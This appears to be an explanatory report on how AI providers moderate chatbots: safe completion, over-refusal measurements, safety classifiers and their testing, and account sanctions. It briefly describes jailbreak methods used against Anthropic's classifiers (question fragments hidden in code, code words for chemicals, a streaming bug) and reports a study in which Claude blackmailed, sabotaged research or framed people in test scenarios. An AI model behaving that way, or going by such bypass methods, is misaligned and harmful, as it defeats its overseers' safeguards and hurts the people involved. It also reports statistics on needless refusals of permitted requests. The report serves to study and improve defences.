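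The test used about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, erotic content or "sensitive information", which includes personal data, defamation and harmful attempts at political influence. Health misinformation was not a category. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an AI grader labelled the answers safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

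In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts involving illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

Helpfulness scores on malicious prompts rose by more than a full point in the controlled comparison. A higher score can be desirable here because the scale gives credit for safe alternatives to a bare refusal. A bare refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2, and useful alternatives can get 3. An answer that warns a would-be shoplifter about the legal consequences therefore counts as more helpful than "I can't help with that".

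The human ratings are stronger evidence because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model wrote which answer. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
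| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers saw no difference in the remaining helpfulness comparisons. With safe completion, they rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison and half as many in the comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the AI grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

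These results are good evidence for using safe completion where the risk lies in dangerous know-how. The main reservation is that OpenAI tested its own method, with reviewers it had recruited. People also tend to prefer longer answers, which probably helped the safe-completion models. The experiments do not show how the method handles false health claims.

Other researchers are trying to improve refusals without retraining the whole model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a way to steer a model to offer explanations and constructive alternatives while still declining the same requests.

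### Training on cases and training on reasons

Any set of training examples leaves gaps. For example, a provider might train its model to decline 5,000 requests for false claims about existing vaccines. If a new vaccine arrives a year later, along with a rumour that the examples don't cover, the model may or may not treat the rumour like the old claims. A model that has learned why such claims are harmful might do better.

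Anthropic relies on this idea in Claude's constitution. The earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgement in particular situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The January 2026 version explains Anthropic's intentions and reasons at length, which Anthropic believes makes good values more likely to develop in training. Anthropic writes in its EU transparency report that Claude learns to judge why content is harmful, "rather than simply memorising a list of banned topics". Human trainers still review Claude's answers during training and reinforce the better ones.

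OpenAI has moved somewhat in the same direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. One foreseeable consequence of the vaccine post is that some parents who read it will not vaccinate their children.

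In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still finds mostly rules of action in the Spec, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters.

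*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, provides direct evidence that reasons help, though it measured the model's own misconduct rather than its refusals of users' requests. In the study's invented scenarios, a model pursuing a goal had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples in which a model resisted a similar temptation, but misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values and explain its choice. When they trained on these examples with the extra instructions removed, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, so the difference probably came from the explanations.

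A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well. Because these conversations did not resemble the test, the result suggests that the model had learned something fairly general. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct was 19 per cent.

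Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. In one experiment, this material cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has used these techniques, along with reinforcement learning, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers do not fully understand why some of the techniques work.

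Something similar may hold for refusals. A model that has learned why the infertility claim endangers children might recognise a new rumour of the same kind, but the study did not test this. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the relevant cases is sensible for some narrow problems. This approach is also easier to check, because a tester can count how often the model declines the requests on a list. A model that relies on judgement may go wrong on requests that nobody thought to test.

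### Over-refusal

Training a model to decline more forbidden requests can also make it decline permitted ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, it might decline a parent's sincere question because it contains the words "vaccine" and "infertile". This can make misinformation worse, because the parent may search elsewhere and find a persuasive but false post.

Researchers test for over-refusal by giving the model harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counting how many it declines. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless despite the word "kill". XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, is a well-known test suite for over-refusal. Results from such tests need to be read alongside results from a test of forbidden requests, since a model that answered everything would never over-refuse. An over-refusal test for health misinformation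 could include the parent's question, the novelist's scene and a doctor's rebuttal.

Yuan and colleagues included harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones among their 620 prompts on biological risks. In the controlled comparison, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point on the four-point scale without reducing safety. That figure is an average over all the prompts, so it does not measure how many harmless ones each model refused.

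The 2025 study by The Future of Free Speech is more relevant to misinformation. In it, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write many lawful but controversial posts. Some of these refusals may have been correct under the companies' own rules, which can restrict lawful content. Both models are from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### How users rate refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how people react when a model declines. Pasch analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer or declare a tie.

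The study distinguishes ethical refusals, in which the model declines for reasons such as safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the ability or information to answer. A model that cannot look up today's gold price gives a technical refusal. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted all the answers. The classifier was right 88 per cent of the time on labelled answers it had not seen in training.

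Normal answers won 36 per cent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won 4 per cent of the time. After adjusting for differences between the models, the length of the answer and how closely it matched the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

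Users were much more tolerant of answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task, preferring them to normal answers in 27 per cent of comparisons. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones, as did refusals that addressed the subject of the prompt. This fits OpenAI's experiments, in which human raters generally preferred safe completion to refusal training.

Some of the refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70 per cent of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, and many of these involved things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Users disliked these refusals more than refusals of flagged prompts. The 70 per cent is not a rate of over-refusal, because the tool may miss prompts that a model is right to refuse. It checks for categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity, so it would probably not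 flag a request for the vaccine post.

A low rating also does not show that a refusal was wrong, because it comes from the person who wanted the answer, not from the parents who might have read the false post. A provider that builds its reward model from such votes will teach its model to refuse less, whether or not the refusals were justified. Pasch also cautions that Chatbot Arena users may not represent users in general.

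### Why a trained refusal can still fail

Training makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee one. A model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely options, so the same request for a false health post can produce a refusal one day and the post the next. Even a low failure rate adds up in a popular product. If a model complied with one in 1,000 such requests, a million requests would produce 1,000 false posts.

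GPT-5 Thinking gave unsafe answers much more often on OpenAI's difficult prompts, where human reviewers rated about one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe. Ordinary conversations contain far fewer such requests, so this figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's answers are unsafe overall.

Models can also fail in situations unlike those in their training. Anthropic used mostly ordinary chats to train Claude 4 to be harmless. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model resorted to blackmail in their tests largely because this training did not carry over well to tasks that involved software tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats, the model behaved better, even though it did not need the tools in those chats.

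Some users try to get around trained refusals, and they sometimes succeed. Providers therefore add separate classifiers, which can block a prompt or an answer even when the model fails to refuse.

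## Filters that check prompts and answers

Filters can stop much of what gets past a trained refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using a sample of prompts that people had written to extract weapons information from an Anthropic model. About 16 per cent worked on a model without safety training, and about 14 per cent on a model with it. Adding a classifier that checks prompts cut this to 2 per cent, and adding another that checks answers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

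Those prompts were all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. There is much less evidence about filters for false health claims, and some kinds of filter can't deal with such claims.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or web addresses that the product rejects. It is fast and takes little computing power, but it ignores context, so it would block both the parent's question and the persuasive post. A user could also get around a ban on "infertile" by writing "can't have babies".

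In hash matching, an algorithm turns an image into a short code, the hash, and the product looks for that code in a database of hashes from known illegal images. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, uses two such algorithms on pictures that users upload, according to the company's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026. One, MD5, finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The other, PhotoDNA, gives similar-looking images similar hashes, so it can recognise a resized picture.

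The hashes come from the child-protection organisations Internet Watch Foundation and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Microsoft's analysts check the images behind them. If an upload matches one, Bing rejects it, returns no search results and reports the available information to law enforcement. Bing blocked 152,961 uploads in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Bing Transparency Report* (2025).

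Trained classifiers can also flag new material, because they learn from examples what a forbidden category looks like. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes using hash matching on uploads together with a classifier from the non-profit Thorn.

A general language model can do a similar job if the provider gives it the written policy and the content and asks whether the content breaks the policy. The provider can then change a rule by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier. Trained classifiers and prompted general models overlap. Anthropic runs several Claude models at once as classifiers, some with only written instructions and others with extra training.

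### How developers build a classifier

Sharma and colleagues began with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden categories, which they call a constitution. This is a separate document from Claude's constitution.

1. Define the categories. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The permitted list helps to limit false positives.
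2. Generate examples. A model without training in refusal wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Vary the examples. The researchers translated and paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A model also invented new jailbreaks.
4. Add a large pool of ordinary, harmless conversations.
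5. Train a language model on all of this to score prompts or answers for harmfulness.
6. Choose the thresholds. The researchers tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on real conversations of several turns.

The last step is partly a policy decision, because someone has to decide how many innocent users the filter may inconvenience.

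A provider could write a similar list for health misinformation. It might forbid posts that present a link between vaccines and infertility as fact, but permit rebuttals, fiction and sincere questions. The generated examples would mostly repeat existing claims, so the classifier might miss a new rumour.

### Checking an answer as the model writes it

The answer classifier in Sharma and colleagues' system calculates a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) to keep up with the text as the chatbot displays it. It stops the display once the score passes the threshold.

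Each training example has only one label, which covers the whole answer. The classifier therefore learns to predict from the opening words whether the full answer will turn out harmful. Because the product can't undo a decision to stop, the researchers gradually switched during training to a score that never falls:

score after t tokens = the highest single-token score among the first t

The product also has to stop displaying an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. During testing, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, and one attack that seemed to defeat the classifier had relied on this error.

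Rebuttals are hard for this kind of filter to judge. Suppose an answer begins, "Many posts say that the measles vaccine makes people infertile." The next sentence could support the claim or reject it. If the filter stops the answer after the first sentence, the reader sees only the false claim.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train the successor to the 2025 system to handle openings that harmful and harmless answers share. They multiply the error at each token by a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens, so a token where z is 3 counts about 400 times as much as one where z is −3. Training then barely penalizes the classifier for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm in an answer that stays harmless. This might help with rebuttals, although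 the researchers tested it only on weapons questions.

### When violations are rare, most flags can be wrong

As an invented example, suppose users hold 10 million conversations and 0.1 per cent of them break a rule. A filter catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other conversations. A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the false ones.

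| | Violations | Permitted conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | |
| After the first filter | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| After the second check | 8,550 | 999 | 90% |

Permitted conversations outnumber violations by about 1,000 to 1, so even if the first filter wrongly flags only half a per cent of them, its false flags outnumber the real violations by about five to one. The second check removes nearly all the false flags, but it also drops 950 real violations, which reduces the share caught from 95 to 85.5 per cent.

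The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If the first wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the second is no more likely to flag that conversation than any other harmless one. If both checks react to the word "infertile", the second might confirm half of the false flags instead of 2 per cent. Only about a quarter of the remaining flags would then be correct.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common violations are. If a rumour during an epidemic raised violations to 1 per cent of conversations, about two thirds of the first filter's flags would be correct.

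### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject and so could help an amateur through a long technical process. They first invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The team offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden weapons questions.

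In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of testing, none of the 113 reports showed a way to get answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Many of the best attempts used innocent-sounding paraphrases or very long answers, and these exploited the grading more than they defeated the filters. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

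The researchers then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. They tested it with machine-generated jailbreaks, including kinds that were not in its training data. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7 per cent.

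The human attackers therefore gave the study good evidence about a system that was too strict, but they did not target the system for which it has good evidence of low refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to reassemble them, which got the question past the prompt classifier. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so the answer looked harmless on its own. Such tricks often make the model's answers worse. Two such tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other.

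Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but cost 50 per cent more to run than the older pair. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that checks everything first and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at this first stage doesn't harm the user because it only leads to a second check.

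In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing because the model has already done the expensive part. If the result passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

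final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This combination caught more attacks than either part alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Two checks that work differently therefore come closer to the independence that the invented example assumes.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attacks | Real traffic refused |
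|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required for Claude Opus 4. The differences in security are less certain because they rest on small counts of serious vulnerabilities (13, 2, 5 and 1). About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design produced no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

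The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's article describes this as the rate for harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the figure is an upper limit on wrongful ones. Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the researchers' own version of the older pair of filters. Chemists probably get more false positives than the average user, since Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

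An exchange classifier would help less against a propagandist who is willing to edit the output. A user could ask for a post about an imaginary herbal tea that makes women infertile, then replace the tea with a vaccine. Neither the prompt nor the answer would mention a vaccine.

### A filter that works from any written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two language models that anyone can download and run. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before answering. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other OpenAI models, including Safety Reasoner, a similar model that the company uses internally.

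In the hardest test, each model had to apply several policies to the same text and earned credit for that text only if it got all of them right. Safety Reasoner did so for 52 per cent of the texts, the larger safeguard model for 46 per cent, the smaller one for 44 per cent and GPT-5 Thinking for 43 per cent. The general models that OpenAI adapted to make the safeguard models scored about 32 per cent.

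These numbers make the models seem less accurate than they are. With ten policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly for 93 per cent of texts, with independent errors, would judge all ten correctly for only 48 per cent.

OpenAI also used two public collections of moderation examples. It reported F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of violations that the filter catches):

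F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both safeguard models scored 83 per cent on a dataset OpenAI published in 2022, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked a chatbot, they scored 79 and 80 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI gave no false-positive rate, so we can't repeat the invented example's arithmetic for these models. It also didn't say how much computing power they need, but warned that checking everything on a large platform can take too much time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models. The models' written reasoning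 can contain invented rules, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy correctly.

Such a filter would be useful in an emergency because nobody has to collect examples first. Minutes after the dam rumour began, a provider could write a rule against posts that cite no official source but state as fact that the dam has burst. The filter could apply that rule without any information about whether the dam was intact.

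### Policies as instructions or as examples

A provider can also show a language model past decisions and let it infer the rule. In September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues) compared the two approaches using posts from the social network Bluesky.

The researchers labelled 4,000 posts by hand under Bluesky's rules. They then tested the same models with instructions and with examples. The instructions were the policy, about 3,000 words of definitions, reasons and detailed rules. The examples were ten earlier posts for each forbidden category and ten safe posts. The table gives results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7 per cent broke the rules.

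| Filter | Guidance | Flags that were correct | Violations caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | Instructions | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | Examples | 53% | 67% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open) | Instructions | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open) | Examples | 31% | 92% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Instructions | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Examples | 27% | 88% | 0.42 |
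| Bluesky's own system | | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

With examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught more violations but also raised more false alarms. The two approaches had about equal F1 scores, but examples required much more computation because the model has to process the extra posts and pictures every time. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with them, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much.

When the instructions gave only definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved how often they flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. This suggests that even a capable model filters poorly when given a vague usage policy.

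The choice of examples also mattered, and typical cases of each category worked best. When the researchers instead used the past violations most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts, especially for rudeness.

The figures are approximate, since 2.7 per cent of 1,000 is only 27 posts, and Bluesky's perfect precision is based on about three of them. Misinformation was not one of the categories. Majumdar and colleagues say that future systems would need outside sources for fact-checking.

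### Tests of existing safety filters

The Bluesky study is also an outside audit of filters already in use. Bluesky's system, which combines automated tools and human moderators, missed 88 per cent of the violations in the random sample.

The researchers also tested Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier for chatbot prompts and answers. Using its own categories, it flagged 15 per cent of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, although none of those posts broke Bluesky's rules. When given Bluesky's policy as instructions, it still flagged over 4 per cent, while the general model Meta built it from flagged 2 per cent. Shieldstral, a newer safety model that can apply different policies, caught 96 per cent of the violations in the random sample, but it flagged a third of all the posts, and only 7 per cent of its flags were correct.

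Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations, so social media posts are a hard test for it. The results still matter to operators that assume a ready-made filter will enforce their own rules.

Gemini's precision was also higher where more posts broke the rules. With the full policy, 55 per cent of its flags were correct in the random sample. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84 per cent of which broke the rules, 88 per cent of Gemini's flags were correct.

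Even people disagree about borderline cases. When two of the researchers compared conflicting decisions by two models, they often disagreed about which decision was better. No filter can have a low error rate on posts like these, because people don't agree on which decisions are errors.

### OpenAI's image classifier and unequal errors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. It is free to organisations that OpenAI approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

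In OpenAI's own evaluation on uploaded images, the classifier would have flagged 48 per cent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be correct. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives results from three companies that tried it early:

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
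- At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- At the moderation company SafetyKit, the classifier found 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The first figure measures precision at a strict threshold, and the third measures recall for one type of image. The second also depends on how readily invideo AI bans people, so it is weaker evidence about the classifier.

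A classifier's average detection rate can hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier caught about 61 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for publishing these figures, which come from its own tests. Other makers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

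Text filters have shown racial disparities too. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. These false positives silence people, a different harm from the image classifier's false negatives, which leave children unprotected.

OpenAI offers only indirect evidence of how gpt-oss-safeguard's performance differs between languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85 per cent of translated exam questions correctly in Spanish, 73 per cent in Swahili and 60 per cent in Yoruba. The test measured general knowledge in a chat, not moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba less well would probably also be worse at telling a vaccine rumour from a rebuttal in that language.

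### Why nobody can match a new false health claim

A hash database of abuse images works because copies of an image stay almost the same and trusted organisations have already decided that each image in it is illegal. Hash matching is less useful against a false claim about a vaccine, which can be worded in many ways. A model asked for 200 versions of the claim would produce 200 different texts, each with its own hash.

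Matching by meaning would deal with the rewording. Software can convert texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and a provider could use these to compare each post with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already rejected. That might work for the infertility claim, which is old, but a new claim would not be in the database until somebody had investigated it.

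Similarity of meaning is also a weak sign of a violation. Majumdar and colleagues selected the 1,000 unmoderated Bluesky posts that most resembled moderated ones. Only 35 per cent broke the rules. The share would have been higher if the sample had included posts that Bluesky caught, but many acceptable posts clearly resemble forbidden ones. The problem could be worse with vaccine claims, since a rebuttal repeats the claim it rejects.

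Companies share some intelligence about misinformation. Microsoft, for example, uses information from outside organisations about possible influence operations to prepare Bing's search and AI features. A provider can learn about a campaign or the subjects it is promoting this way, but someone still has to judge each new claim.

### What can follow a flag

An image generator can block either the prompt or the finished image. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a monitor checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, then checks the finished image before the user receives it. Filtering images is easier than filtering a chat because the product can hold back a whole image without interrupting anything.

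Blocking makes sense when most flags are correct. If only 16 per cent are, as after the first filter in the invented example, blocking would frustrate tens of thousands of innocent users. A less accurate filter suits a milder response, such as limiting the chatbot to a short factual reply or passing the conversation to a slower model that handles difficult cases better. Anthropic's practice of adding instructions to the system prompt is also milder than a block, since Claude still answers.

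When a prompt might expose users to content such as self-harm, violence, hate or misleading information, Microsoft says Bing may withhold the generated answer, steer the user to a different topic, or send the user to ordinary web search. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, and how often Bing blocks too much or too little, but the report doesn't include the figures.

Ordinary search results work quite well for the question about the dam. They can lead the user to a local news site or the emergency services, and the user can see who published each report and when. But they may also put the rumour at the top of the page, without the warning that a cautious chatbot would add.

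## Warnings, suspensions, bans and appeals

When a filter blocks a message, the user can rephrase it and try again, so providers also act against accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a graduated response, in which sanctions become harsher for more severe or repeated violations. Sanctions can range from a warning to a permanent ban, and for a few kinds of content the company may also report the user to the authorities.

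### Severity and repetition

Severity is how much harm a single act could do, and repetition is how often a user breaks the rules over time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) names both among the factors that determine a sanction, together with legal requirements. A simplified scale might look like this:

| | First violation | Repeated violations |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The model declines, and the user may get a warning | Slower access, then a suspension |
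| Severe | Immediate suspension or ban | Ban, and possibly a report to the authorities |

Neither company commits to a fixed scale of penalties. Their policies list actions they "may" take, which lets staff consider the circumstances but means users can't predict the penalty for a violation.

Repeated flags also help to show whether the first was a mistake. Suppose one user in 1,000 breaks a rule in every conversation. A filter catches 95 per cent of those conversations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everybody else's. If the filter flags a user's first conversation, there is a 16 per cent chance that the user is a violator. If it flags the next one too, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

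That calculation assumes that false flags fall on innocent users at random, which is often untrue. A researcher who studies vaccine rumours might ask about infertility every day, and the same filter might flag her every time. A provider that only counted flags would grow more confident each week that she was a propagandist. Somebody has to read the conversations before a count of flags can justify a ban.

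### A warning with a 24-hour suspension

A warning tells users that they may have broken a rule and explains what could happen next. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced one for people who try to obtain sexual material about children through ChatGPT. ChatGPT already blocked such requests, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), so the warning is meant to affect what people do afterwards.

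The warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the user to specialist help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though the specialist support stays available. Newsroom America reports that further violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

Even the first step includes a suspension because the act is so serious. If OpenAI closed the account immediately, the person could move to another product without seeing the offer of help. The company developed the approach with advice from child-protection organisations and from Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

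A warning could also help against health misinformation, for a different reason. The frightened mother who asks for a post about vaccines and infertility thinks the claim is true and may not know that a rule forbids the post. A message that explained the rule and linked to the evidence might change her mind. The supplement seller knows the claim is false, so a warning would mainly show him which wording had triggered the filter.

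### Ending the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic introduced a feature that lets its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a chat. It described this as exploratory work on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system has interests that people should protect. Claude was to use the feature only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to change the subject had failed. Claude was not to end a chat with someone who seemed at risk of harming themselves or others. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a conversation.

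In October 2026 Anthropic added a matching rule for users to its usage policy. The rule, which took effect on 12 November, forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It is for extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction or the testing of models.

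*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) describes ending the conversation as the main enforcement method and points out that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for cruelty. Anthropic could still ban a user for it, because the company reserves the right to suspend or terminate access for any violation of the policy.

Ending a conversation is a mild sanction, since the user normally keeps the account and can open a new chat. But the new chat does not include the earlier messages, so a user who has spent an hour pressuring the model to drop its refusals has to start over.

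ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

### Limits on sharing and speed

Some sanctions leave the account open but restrict what the user can do with it. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing particular content, such as a link to a chat. It can also hide a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built for others) or remove it from the GPT Store.

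Blocking a shared link would hardly affect the persuasive vaccine post, because the user can copy the text to a social network. Hiding a GPT is more effective. If an anti-vaccine group published one that told visitors the vaccine causes infertility, removing it from the store would cut off much of its audience without closing anyone's account.

A provider can also throttle an account by capping how many requests it can send in a given time. Anthropic lists throttling among its possible responses to a suspected violation. It suits the case of the 200 versions because much of the harm comes from the volume. At ten requests an hour, the user would need 20 hours to collect all the posts one at a time, while the novelist would barely notice the limit. But a user can get around the limit by asking for 20 versions in each request, so the provider would also have to cap the amount of text.

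### Bans and replacement accounts

A ban ends a user's access to the product, but it works only if the user can't easily come back. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and others from giving them access. It also prohibits spreading malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection.

To enforce a ban, a provider has to recognise the same person behind a new name. It could compare payment details, phone numbers or devices, or look for the same unusual requests. Each of these signals can point to the wrong person. If two sisters share a laptop, for example, a ban on one could lead the provider to close the other's account.

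Companies can also exchange information about offenders. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, in which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation on their platforms. Sharing signals about health misinformation would be harder, because the companies don't agree on what they forbid. For example, a user whom Anthropic banned for an honest mistake about a vaccine might not have broken any of OpenAI's rules.

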